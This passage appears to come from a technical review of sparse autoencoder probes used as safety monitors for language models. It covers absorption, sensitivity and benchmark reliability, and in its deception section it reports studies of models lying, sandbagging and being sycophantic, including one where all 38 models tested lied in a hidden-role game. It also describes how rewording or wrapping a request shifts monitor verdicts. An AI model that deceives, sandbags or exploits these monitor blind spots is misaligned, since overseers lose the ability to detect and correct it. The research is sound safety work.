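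Bricken and colleagues also trained the SAE on extra biology text so that it would represent biological concepts more accurately. The extra text made errors on biology count for more in the SAE's loss, and it improved the classifier on every dataset except the human one.

Max-pooling suits SAE latents because each is zero on most tokens and positive where its concept appears, so the maximum shows whether the concept appeared. The maximum of a single raw activation coordinate doesn't show this, because models spread each concept over many coordinates. Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooling greatly improved SAE probes on GPT-4o but made raw probes worse. Their pooled SAE probes generally beat raw probes on familiar data. When the data shifted between English and other languages or between single messages and conversations, the SAE probes generalised worse than last-token raw probes in two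 of four cases.

These comparisons leave open whether the advantage comes from the SAE or from reading the whole prompt. To find out, Kantamneni and colleagues built a raw probe that learns which tokens to read. It computes the score

$$s=\sum_t a_t\,(v^\top x_t),\qquad a_t=\frac{\exp(q^\top x_t)}{\sum_u \exp(q^\top x_u)}$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The learned vector $q$ sets how much weight each token gets, and the learned vector $v$ scores the tokens. This is called an attention probe because attention layers weight tokens in a similar way.

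When SAE probes and raw-activation probes both used only the last token, SAE probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooling the SAE latents across tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the raw-activation baseline could also include attention probes. Much of the apparent benefit of SAEs therefore came from comparing a probe that used every token with one that used a single token, though some benefit remained.

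Pooling also matters less when the relevant information is concentrated in one token. In the DeepMind study, max-pooling did only slightly better than reading the token that ends the user's turn. Smith and colleagues suspect that Gemma collects information about harm at that token.

### An SAE monitor in production

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, uses SAE probes to find personal information in messages to its AI agents. It built the probes with Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) calls this the first known use of SAEs in a company's guardrails for language models.

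The system runs each message through Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that works alongside the main one. An SAE with 32,768 latents encodes Llama's activations, and a classifier labels each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Rakuten did not want to train on its customers' personal data, so Goodfire trained the probes on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones.

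On the real messages, SAE probes found more of the personal information than raw probes or attention probes. Attention probes did worse even after Goodfire tried many settings and several designs, so the explanation for much of Anthropic's result does not apply here. On synthetic data, SAE probes beat raw probes in Japanese and mixed-language tests but not in English-only tests.

Goodfire had not expected SAE probes to perform better and suggests several reasons why they did. The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier studies. The SAE has eight times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, while earlier SAEs often had 32 times as many, and a smaller dictionary may split concepts less finely. The probes also classify single tokens rather than whole prompts, and much of the text is in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support.

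Synthetic training data alone cannot explain the result, since Bricken and colleagues also trained on synthetic prompts and their SAE classifier lost its lead on the human dataset. However, there is some evidence that SAE probes tolerate synthetic data well. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam detectors on between one and ten real spam emails plus imitations written by a language model. SAE probes kept improving even when the imitations expanded the set 10- or 20-fold. The gains for raw linear probes tapered off, and a method based on the average activation of each class got much worse.

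Goodfire also fine-tuned a much smaller language model directly on the task. This model matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat them when partial matches counted. Goodfire's argument for the probes is that new categories of information are easy to add. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* trains a detector without unsafe examples, and SAE codes raised the detector's mean AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806.

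### Deception and sycophancy

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, compared SAE probes with raw probes on deception. Smith and colleagues report that raw linear probes did better, and Goodfire cites the same work as evidence that SAE probes generalise less well. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports that an SAE probe for sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, was also less accurate than the raw probe, but was easier to interpret because it had a few large weights.

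In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found that probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) codes and on raw activations performed almost equally. They used the same layer of Gemma-2-27B for both, with an SAE of 131,072 latents. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. They also trained separate probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half. Those probes read the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last answer was deceptive.

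| Kind of lie | Raw, trained on other lies | SAE, trained on other lies | Raw, trained on the same lies | SAE, trained on the same lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hiding that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

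The AUROCs for probes trained on other lies are of little use for comparing SAE codes with raw activations. Most are near or below 0.5, and two detectors that both fail will have similar scores whatever their inputs contain. The probes trained on the same lies are more informative, because most of them work and using SAE codes lowers their AUROC by at most 0.03. So in this model, the SAE kept most of what a linear probe could use to recognise a familiar kind of lie. DeepMind's probes also lost very little on familiar prompts, so the two studies are compatible.

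A few interpretable directions may still generalise better, but they don't have to come from an SAE. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-play scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception from Apollo's datasets. For their directions, they used the principal components of the training activations. A language model read the examples at either end of each of the top 100 components and judged whether the contrast would carry over to other settings.

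Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components with the best ratings. This raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. The 19 components with the highest variance did much worse than the 19 best-rated ones on both. Principal components are themselves a compression chosen for variance, but the top 100 retained enough information for a probe trained on the test domain to reach at least 0.869 on every dataset, so the difficulty was knowing which of them to use.

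### Finding flaws in training data

SAE latents have been most useful to these teams for checking the data. When Smith and colleagues looked for latents that separated HarmBench from Alpaca, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the main experiments. The raw probes benefited from the cleaning too, so their AUROC of 0.999 partly reflects work done with an SAE.

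Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responded to academic formatting instructions, which their SAE classifier treated as a sign of harmlessness. They added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, in three versions each. Both the SAE classifier and the raw classifier then rated almost all the prompts harmless. Phrases chosen by inspecting the raw classifier's largest weights were far less effective. Inspecting the latent had therefore revealed a weakness in the raw classifier that was not obvious from its own weights.

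Simpler methods can find some of these problems. In a dataset of human and AI writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found that an SAE latent for punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They later ran an ordinary probe on raw activations over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation. SAEs still have a practical advantage, since labelled latents are already available for some models and can show several patterns separately, whereas a single probe combines them into one score.

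In one case, an SAE latent seems to have avoided errors in a dataset's labels because the SAE was trained without labels. Kantamneni and colleagues studied CoLA, a standard set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text matched the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents, which did considerably better than a probe on raw activations. Both probes had been trained on the faulty labels. The latent was no better across all sentences, however, because it made more mistakes on the undisputed ones.

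### Lost information and too few latents

An SAE probe can do badly because the SAE lost the signal or because the developer gave the probe too few latents. DeepMind's results show both effects. Using only one latent clearly hurt performance even on the training prompts, but this effect mostly disappeared with five or more. The loss in the reconstruction was tiny on familiar prompts and became apparent only after the distribution shift.

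The 113-dataset test cannot separate the two as well, because its SAE probes never used more than 128 latents. Its probes did improve with more latents, and SAEs that allowed more active latents per token also produced better probes, but dictionary size made little difference. Similarly, Tyagi and Heimersheim found that on spam, an SAE with about 262,000 latents, of which 259 were typically active, did worse than one with 16,384 latents and 408 active.

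A fair test of single latents should also limit the raw activations to one number. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) used the same method to select one latent and one raw coordinate per class on 600 texts, then tested both on another 1,200. The raw coordinates were better detectors. Because both sides were limited to one number, that limit alone cannot explain why the latents did worse, although the latents and coordinates were selected from different numbers of candidates.

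How a developer chooses latents matters as well as how many they choose. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. Removing the probe's direction from the activations changed the model's true-or-false answer on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 latents best aligned with that direction changed the answer on only 6.1%. Removing a different 16, chosen by a method that also considered how strongly each latent fired, changed it on 17.6%. The experiment measured influence on the model's answers rather than detection, but it shows that a poor choice of latents can make a concept look absent from the code.

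Tillman and Mossing tested whether making the code sparse hurts probe performance. Their SAE first computes a provisional value for each of its half a million latents, then sets nearly all of these values to zero. The provisional values are a linear function of the activation, and there are enough of them that computing them need not lose any information. With max-pooling, probes on the provisional values did no better than probes on the final code, so setting most latents to zero did little or no harm to probe performance on those moderation tasks.

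Bricken and colleagues tried to restore what their SAE had missed by giving the classifier, alongside the latents, a prediction based on the residual (the difference between the true activation and its reconstruction). This closed the gap in cases where the SAE classifier had trailed the raw-activation classifier. But a classifier that used the residual alone did about as well as either. They tentatively suggest that the sparsity penalty makes latents too weak, which leaves a faint copy of each concept in the residual. If so, the residual contains much that the latents also captured, and the improvement from adding it does not measure how much information the code lost.

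## Why SAE latents and their labels miss cases

The texts that most strongly activate a latent for harmful requests can show that it also activates on harmless ones, but not which harmful requests it fails to activate on. These misses matter most when a monitor relies on one or a few latents. The sparsity term in the SAE's loss can cause misses even when the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly.

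### Feature absorption

Suppose a model represents "harmful request" and "weapons request" as orthogonal unit vectors $u$ and $v$, and that every weapons request is harmful. Of 100 harmful requests, 30 concern weapons and have the activation $u+v$, and the other 70 have the activation $u$.

The obvious dictionary has one latent per direction. The harm latent fires (takes a value above zero) with strength 1 on all 100 requests, and the weapons latent fires with the same strength on 30 of them. The sparsity penalty therefore applies to 130 units of activation.

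The SAE can do better by adding the harm direction to the weapons latent, which then rebuilds $u+v$ by itself. The harm latent is now unnecessary on weapons requests. The encoder can turn it off there by measuring how far the activation points along $u-v$ instead of $u$:

$$(u-v)\cdot u = 1, \qquad (u-v)\cdot(u+v) = 0$$

| | One latent per direction | Weapons latent also carries harm |
|---|---|---|
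| Requests on which the harm latent fires | 100 | 70 |
| Requests on which the weapons latent fires | 30 | 30 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Activation that the penalty counts | 130 | 100 |

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and proved that it lowers the loss in this kind of set-up. If the weapons latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the harm direction, the expected sparsity cost is

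$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{general}}$$

where $p_{\text{both}}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{\text{general}}$ the probability that only the general one is. Among the 100 harmful requests these are 0.3 and 0.7, so the cost falls steadily from 1.3 to 1.0 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Some SAEs multiply each latent's strength by the length of its direction, as Templeton and colleagues' do. The combined direction has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the total would be about 112 rather than 100, which is still less than 130. An SAE with a fixed number of active latents has no penalty to lower, but absorption frees a place that it can use to reconstruct something else.

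A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the harm latent fires would catch 70 of the 100 requests. A probe that uses both latents could catch all 100, so in Li and Shen's terms this is an accessibility gap, not an information gap. But the probe would learn to give the weapons latent weight only if its training data included labelled weapons requests, and a broad concept like harm may have a great many such exceptions.

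Absorption can't explain all the failures in the DeepMind study, though. Probes on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, and pure absorption leaves the reconstruction intact.

The example is also tidier than real activations, where features vary in strength and a specific feature sometimes appears without the general one. Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial features to test both conditions. When the specific feature appeared alone 5% of the time, the general latent still fired alongside it, but at 0.67 instead of 1. When they varied the strength of the general feature instead, its latent fired at 0.22 with both features at full strength, and not at all once the general feature fell to 0.75. They call this partial absorption. A monitor with a threshold on the general latent could miss these cases too.

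### Absorption in trained SAEs

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using the first letter of a word, because this concept has an indisputable right answer. They compared latents from Gemma Scope SAEs with linear probes on the raw activations of Gemma-2-2B. No SAE's first-letter latents did as well as the probes.

One latent at layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S, but on "short", a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction for S as the first latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much. Deleting it greatly weakened the model's preference for the right letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the S component from its direction. The information about S was therefore in a latent that nobody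 would pick to detect it.

The team found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of open ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Allowing more latents to be active at once doesn't solve the problem, because the first-letter latents then fire on more of the right words but also on more wrong ones. The measured rates are probably too low, since the team counted a case only when the main latents did not fire at all and one other latent clearly dominated. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several latents share the absorbed concept.

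Spelling is very different from safety, so the rate for a concept like harm could be higher or lower. But the same incentive exists wherever a specific feature nearly always comes with a general one.

### Feature sensitivity

Absorption is one reason a latent might miss cases. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured misses from any cause. They collected 15 texts that activated a latent, asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts, and defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated it.

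In an SAE with about a million latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, most latents did well on the test. But of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard interpretability test, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. A latent can therefore seem clear to a person reading its examples and still miss most of the similar texts.

The language model might have written poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues checked 62 texts that had failed to activate their latents. Human judges, who didn't know which texts had activated the latent, rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it.

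Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. This is awkward for safety monitors, because a larger SAE is the obvious way to capture rare concepts. The test excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and latents that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the examples. Together these filters removed 79% of latents in the million-latent SAEs, probably including most latents for anything as rare as nerve-agent synthesis.

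### Fixed budgets of active latents

In an SAE that keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring latents, whether a latent fires depends on the other latents' scores as well as its own. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase of it. They trained three SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 for each combination of three widths and three values of $k$.

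| Active latents allowed ($k$) | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Width made almost no difference. As $k$ rose, reconstruction improved, and squared error in the widest SAEs fell from 1.35 to 0.89. A developer who chose an SAE by reconstruction alone would therefore have picked one with the least reliable latents.

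Allowing more latents to fire makes them less reliable, because a larger budget admits latents that score only just above the cutoff, and a small change of wording can push these below it. In one case, a latent ranked 128th when 128 were allowed to fire. After a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content, it ranked 155th and no longer fired. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6% of the time.

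Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with sensitivity rising as SAEs allowed more active latents. This may be because they mostly used each latent's strongest examples, which are far from any cutoff, while Huang and colleagues counted every text on which a latent fired at all. If so, allowing more active latents adds unreliable weak activations without necessarily making the strong ones less reliable, and a monitor could ignore the weak ones.

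Huang and colleagues' figures may not apply directly to monitors, because the study averaged each text's activations into one vector before encoding it, whereas many monitors encode each token separately. The study's "rare" latents also fired on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, and dangerous requests are typically rarer than that.

### Changes in context and formatting

Attackers usually put a harmful request inside a story, a form or a list of other tasks. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma made mild, harmless changes of this kind to 1,000 everyday prompts and ran both versions through 27 SAEs from eight language models. They compared the latents active at the last token of the same phrase in each version, and measured overlap as the share of latents active in either version that were active in both.

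Mei and Ma then applied the same changes to a test set of 300 harmful and benign prompts and checked how often a safety probe's classification changed. They had trained the probes only on unaltered prompts, using SAE codes from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B as input.

| Change to the prompt | Overlap of active latents | Verdicts changed, Gemma | Verdicts changed, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence added | 0.38 | 6.1% | 7.5% |
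| Competing task added | 0.36 | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| Instruction about how to respond added | 0.39 | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Request placed in a template | 0.38 | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Extra punctuation | 0.69 | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Minor words swapped | 0.78 | 4.6% | 5.5% |

Adding one irrelevant sentence replaced nearly half of the active latents, but over 90% of the probes' classifications stayed the same, and their AUROC stayed above 0.90 throughout. A probe with hundreds of weights can evidently still work when many latents change, whereas a monitor that depended on a single latent would have no others to use if that one changed.

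The number of latents that changed was also a poor guide to how many verdicts changed. Extra punctuation changed about as many of Llama's verdicts as an unrelated sentence did, although it disturbed far fewer latents. Mei and Ma reversed roughly 72% of the probes' errors on altered prompts by restoring about 20 latents per prompt to their original values, so a small share of the latents caused most of the errors.

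Even before anyone altered the wording, these probes missed 23.3% of harmful prompts in Gemma and 33.3% in Llama at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Mei and Ma didn't run a probe on raw activations for comparison, so it's unclear from their results how much of the instability comes from the SAE. Some of it certainly comes from the language model, because in Pythia, a small model, blocking attention to the added text removed over 90% of the change in the affected latents.

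### Labels as a second intermediate representation

A developer with 16,000 latents can't read examples for all of them, so the usual shortcut is to search the automatic labels for a word like "deception" and monitor whatever comes up. This adds another stage to the monitor, because the developer selects latents by the phrases that a language model wrote about them.

The label has its own upstream objective, which is to describe the texts that activate the latent. Researchers usually test it by asking another language model to predict from the label which texts will activate the latent. This test measures little of the latent's recall for the concept that the label names. In the weapons example, the harm latent fires on 70 requests, all of them harmful. The label "harmful requests" accurately describes those 70 but doesn't show that the latent fails to fire on another 30 harmful requests.

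Labels can also be too broad. In early trials, Tian and colleagues showed the language model a latent's automatic label along with its examples. Fewer of the texts it wrote then activated the latent, apparently because some labels were vague or overly general. The team therefore left the labels out, so their published sensitivities show how a latent performs for someone who understands exactly what it responds to, and a developer who has only the label should expect more misses.

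### The Secret Agenda

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested labelled latents on lies told by language models. They adapted a party game in which players belong to secret factions. The model receives a transcript of earlier rounds and learns that it is the hidden leader of the Fascists, who win if the others elect it president. The other players then ask which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

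The team then examined Gemma 2 with a Gemma Scope SAE. Latents with the labels "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate during most of the lies. Only one of the latents they expected to activate did so reliably, and its label was about secrecy.

They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by turning over 100 deception-related latents up or down, but no single one prevented the lie. The same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas. One possible explanation is that latents labelled "deception" represent deception as a topic, as in a news story about a fraud, and not the act of deceiving someone.

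There were exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once sometimes prevented the lie, but it badly damaged the model's writing. At least one label had some connection with the behaviour, since turning up a latent labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise produced no lies.

The study is a useful warning, but it can't show that SAEs generally fail to detect lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary and list many of the study's limits themselves. They ran between 2 and 30 trials per model. The prompt told models to play "ruthlessly to win", so the lies were moves in a game that the user had asked for, and a latent for dishonesty might reasonably respond to them differently than to other lies. The team also doesn't report how often latents fired on lies and on matched honest answers, so readers can't calculate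 recall or false alarm rates.

Above all, the design can't distinguish bad labels from information missing in the latents, because the team picked latents by their labels and didn't train a probe on all the latents for the same lies. Moustafa and colleagues trained such probes on a larger Gemma model and other kinds of lie, and found them nearly as good as probes on raw activations. This suggests that choosing latents by label may be a bigger problem than what the SAE leaves out.

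DeLeeuw and colleagues did examine unlabelled latents in a second experiment, where they gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading. Plots of the SAE activations showed separate clusters for responses where the model made the illegal trade and those where it refused. But the latents that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", so they may only have distinguished text about placing a trade from other text. The experiment also sorted responses by whether the model traded, not by whether it lied, and the team didn't test a classifier on new cases.

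### Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies

The best-known attempt to reduce absorption changes the SAE's loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries nested inside one another, like Russian dolls. Each has to reconstruct the activation by itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m} \rVert_2^2$$

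Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, and the sum runs over the chosen dictionary sizes. The full loss also has an auxiliary term, and the SAE still limits how many latents can be active.

In the weapons example, suppose the harm latent belongs to the smallest dictionary and the weapons latent only to a larger one. On a weapons request, the small dictionary has a squared error of 1 if the harm latent fires, because its reconstruction lacks only $v$. If absorption stops the harm latent from firing, the reconstruction also lacks $u$ and the error is 2. Over 30 requests, full absorption adds 30 to the error and reduces the sparsity penalty by $30\lambda$, so it no longer lowers the total loss if $\lambda$ is below 1. A little absorption still lowers the loss, because moving a small share $\delta$ of the harm direction adds only $30\delta^2$ to the error and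 reduces the penalty by $30\lambda\delta$. The nested loss should therefore reduce absorption but not quite eliminate it.

On artificial features, Bussmann and colleagues found that the general latent in a Matryoshka SAE kept firing alongside its specific cases, whereas in a standard SAE it stopped. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard ones, and probes limited to a few latents performed better. Their reconstruction was slightly worse, so in this case giving up some performance on the upstream objective helped detection.

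Tian and colleagues found that the latents of Matryoshka SAEs also became less sensitive as the dictionary grew, so these SAEs don't solve insensitivity in general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that retraining an SAE isn't guaranteed to produce the same useful latents. Developers may then need to rebuild a monitor that relies on particular latents.

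Huang and colleagues tried to fix the cutoff problem by adding a loss term that penalises the SAE when a latent active on a text scores too low on a paraphrase, compared with the latents just below the cutoff. On new texts, the sensitivity of GPT-2's rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no change in reconstruction. Sensitivity rose by only 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it was already above 0.9, and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma-2-9B. A cruder method, which forced a wide gap at the cutoff for every text, made rare latents less sensitive and quadrupled the reconstruction error. None of these experiments tested whether a safety monitor would catch more cases.

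Developers can also keep the SAE unchanged and train the probe on altered prompts. Mei and Ma retrained their probes with five altered copies of each training prompt, chosen either at random or by favoring those that disturbed the latents most. Over five runs, the Gemma probe missed 20.5% of harmful prompts with random copies and 17.7% with the more disruptive ones. For Llama the figures were 24.4% and 23.6%, and neither selection method had a consistently higher AUROC.

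## Whether better SAE scores predict better detection

Developers who publish an SAE usually report how much variance it explains, how many latents are active on a typical token, and how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from its label (the automatic interpretability score). Someone building a monitor may have to choose an SAE from these figures alone, which can be misleading. In Huang and colleagues' paraphrase experiment, the SAEs with the lowest reconstruction error had the least reliable rare latents. Large improvements to an SAE, such as far more latents or longer training, have often produced better single-latent detectors, but smaller differences in scores predict little about detection.

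### What low reconstruction error guarantees

Suppose a linear probe with weights $w$ works well on raw activations. Running it on the SAE's reconstruction instead changes its score by $w^\top(x-\hat{x})$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average squared change:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^\top(x-\hat{x})\right)^2\right] \le \lVert w\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$$

An SAE with a low enough error therefore preserves every linear probe, including one for harm, but the error may have to be very low. In the two-coordinate example, the harm probe has weights of length 1 and the harm signal has variance 1. The topic code's squared error is also 1, so the inequality allows the code to lose the whole signal, and it does. To guarantee a squared change in the probe's output below a tenth of the signal's variance, the code would have to explain over 99.9% of the total variance.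 Many published SAEs explain 65% to 85%, so whether they preserve a harm probe depends on which directions the error falls in.

Deshpande (2026) proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same number of active latents but preserve different linear readouts. In the proof, each reconstruction distorts a different one of two coordinates by the same amount and leaves the other intact. If one coordinate represented harm, only one of the reconstructions would distort a harm probe's input, and neither score would show which one.

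### OpenAI's scaling study

The best early evidence that SAE training helps detection comes from OpenAI. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations and found that reconstruction error fell smoothly as they added latents and compute. They did not consider low reconstruction error the end goal, because an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly, yet uninformatively, by giving each one its own latent.

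They therefore also collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, fitted a one-input probe to every latent and recorded the best result for each task. On GPT-2 small, SAEs with more latents generally did better. On GPT-4, the results improved throughout the SAE's training, even though that training used no labels. The best latents also beat the best single coordinates of the residual stream, whereas *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* found the opposite.

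Larger dictionaries may do better partly because they offer more latents to choose from. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose probes used up to 128 latents, found that dictionary size made little difference. But having more latents can't explain the improvement during training, when dictionary size was fixed.

The number of active latents had a less consistent effect. Allowing more of them reduces reconstruction error, but on GPT-2 small, probe results first improved and then got worse as the number increased. The probes read each latent's value before the SAE set the smaller values to zero, so this test could not detect cases where a latent failed to fire.

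The study also shows that a reconstruction score can overstate how well an SAE preserves a model's performance. One common score measures how much of a model's ability to predict text remains when its activations are replaced with their reconstructions, compared with setting them to zero. The 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2%, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

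### Changing reconstruction and probing separately

Lowering an SAE's reconstruction error can leave the accuracy of probes that read its code almost unchanged. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) took existing SAEs and replaced the fixed function that determines how strongly latents fire with a trainable ratio of two polynomials. They then fine-tuned the SAEs while keeping the number of active latents about the same. For one SAE on the small model Pythia-160M, squared error fell by 35% and the damage from substituting reconstructions for the model's activations fell by 45%, but the average accuracy of probes on eight tasks barely changed.

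*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) found that detection can improve without better SAE scores. A standard latent responds to an activation's length as well as its direction, although many language models remove most of the information about length before each layer's next computation. Naihin and Stambler trained an SAE for Qwen3-8B that could adjust how much weight it gave length, and it learned to give it little. Explained variance and the share of latents that a language model rated interpretable (about 20%) stayed the same, but single latents became much better detectors.

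| Change to the SAE | Reconstruction | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable activation function (Yin and colleagues) | Squared error (×100) from 2.12 to 1.38 | All latents: from 93.69% to 93.71% |
| Less weight on length (Naihin and Stambler) | Explained variance from 0.770 to 0.771 | One latent: from 66.7% to 81.3% |

Yin and colleagues meant their probing test only as a sanity check that the new SAE was no worse than the original. The test compares one pair of SAEs and includes no probe on raw activations, so we can't tell whether the original SAE already kept nearly all the information these tasks needed. If it did, better reconstruction could have improved the probes' performance only slightly.

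The two studies also measured different things. A probe on all latents tests whether they contain the information at all, while a probe on one latent tests whether the SAE has concentrated it there. The advantage of Naihin and Stambler's modified SAE shrank from 14.6 to 9.4 percentage points when probes could use five latents, and the standard SAE did better on sentiment. Their change would probably matter most to a monitor that relies on very few latents.

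### Known features and random baselines

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's true features, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used artificial activations made from a known list. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, exactly the capacity needed to represent the data.

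When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK, which fixes the total number of active latents for each batch instead, recovered 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

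Explained variance was therefore a very poor guide to how many features an SAE had found. However, Korznikov and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction. They didn't train probes to detect the missing features, and a probe might have found some of them by combining several latents.

Their second experiment used real activations from Gemma-2-2B. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions. One had a decoder fixed at its random starting values, another had a fixed random encoder, and the third could adjust its decoder directions but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the random starting directions. They summarise the results as follows:

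| Score | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of single-latent probes | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Causal editing tests whether changing some latents alters one fact in the model's answers without altering others. For example, a successful edit could make the model answer that Paris is in Japan while it still answers that Parisians speak French.

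These results mean a good score can't prove that an SAE has found a model's real features. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a human concept by chance. But the restricted SAEs were far from entirely random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction orthogonal to that starting point, which is high in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The two stricter versions explained only about 60% of the variance and did clearly worse at causal editing.

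The probing result also needs careful interpretation, because a probe uses the encoder's output. With a trained encoder and a random decoder, single-latent probes did as well as those on the fully trained SAE, with an accuracy of 0.70 in one comparison. With a random encoder, accuracy fell to 0.65, about the same as *SAEBench* reports for raw coordinates at that layer. Training the encoder therefore helped only a little.

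A random baseline also can't show whether an SAE is good enough for a monitor. A random code with enough latents might preserve nearly all the information about harm, and a probe on it would then work well. That result would be evidence against the claim that the latents are the model's own concepts, but not against using the code for detection. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

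### SAEBench and its reliability

*SAEBench* compares over 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures and concludes that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse but gave better probes, as Bussmann and colleagues had also found. ReLU SAEs, the oldest type, reconstructed worst, yet the large ones with over 200 active latents had the best single-latent probes. Enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and interpretability scores but made absorption worse.

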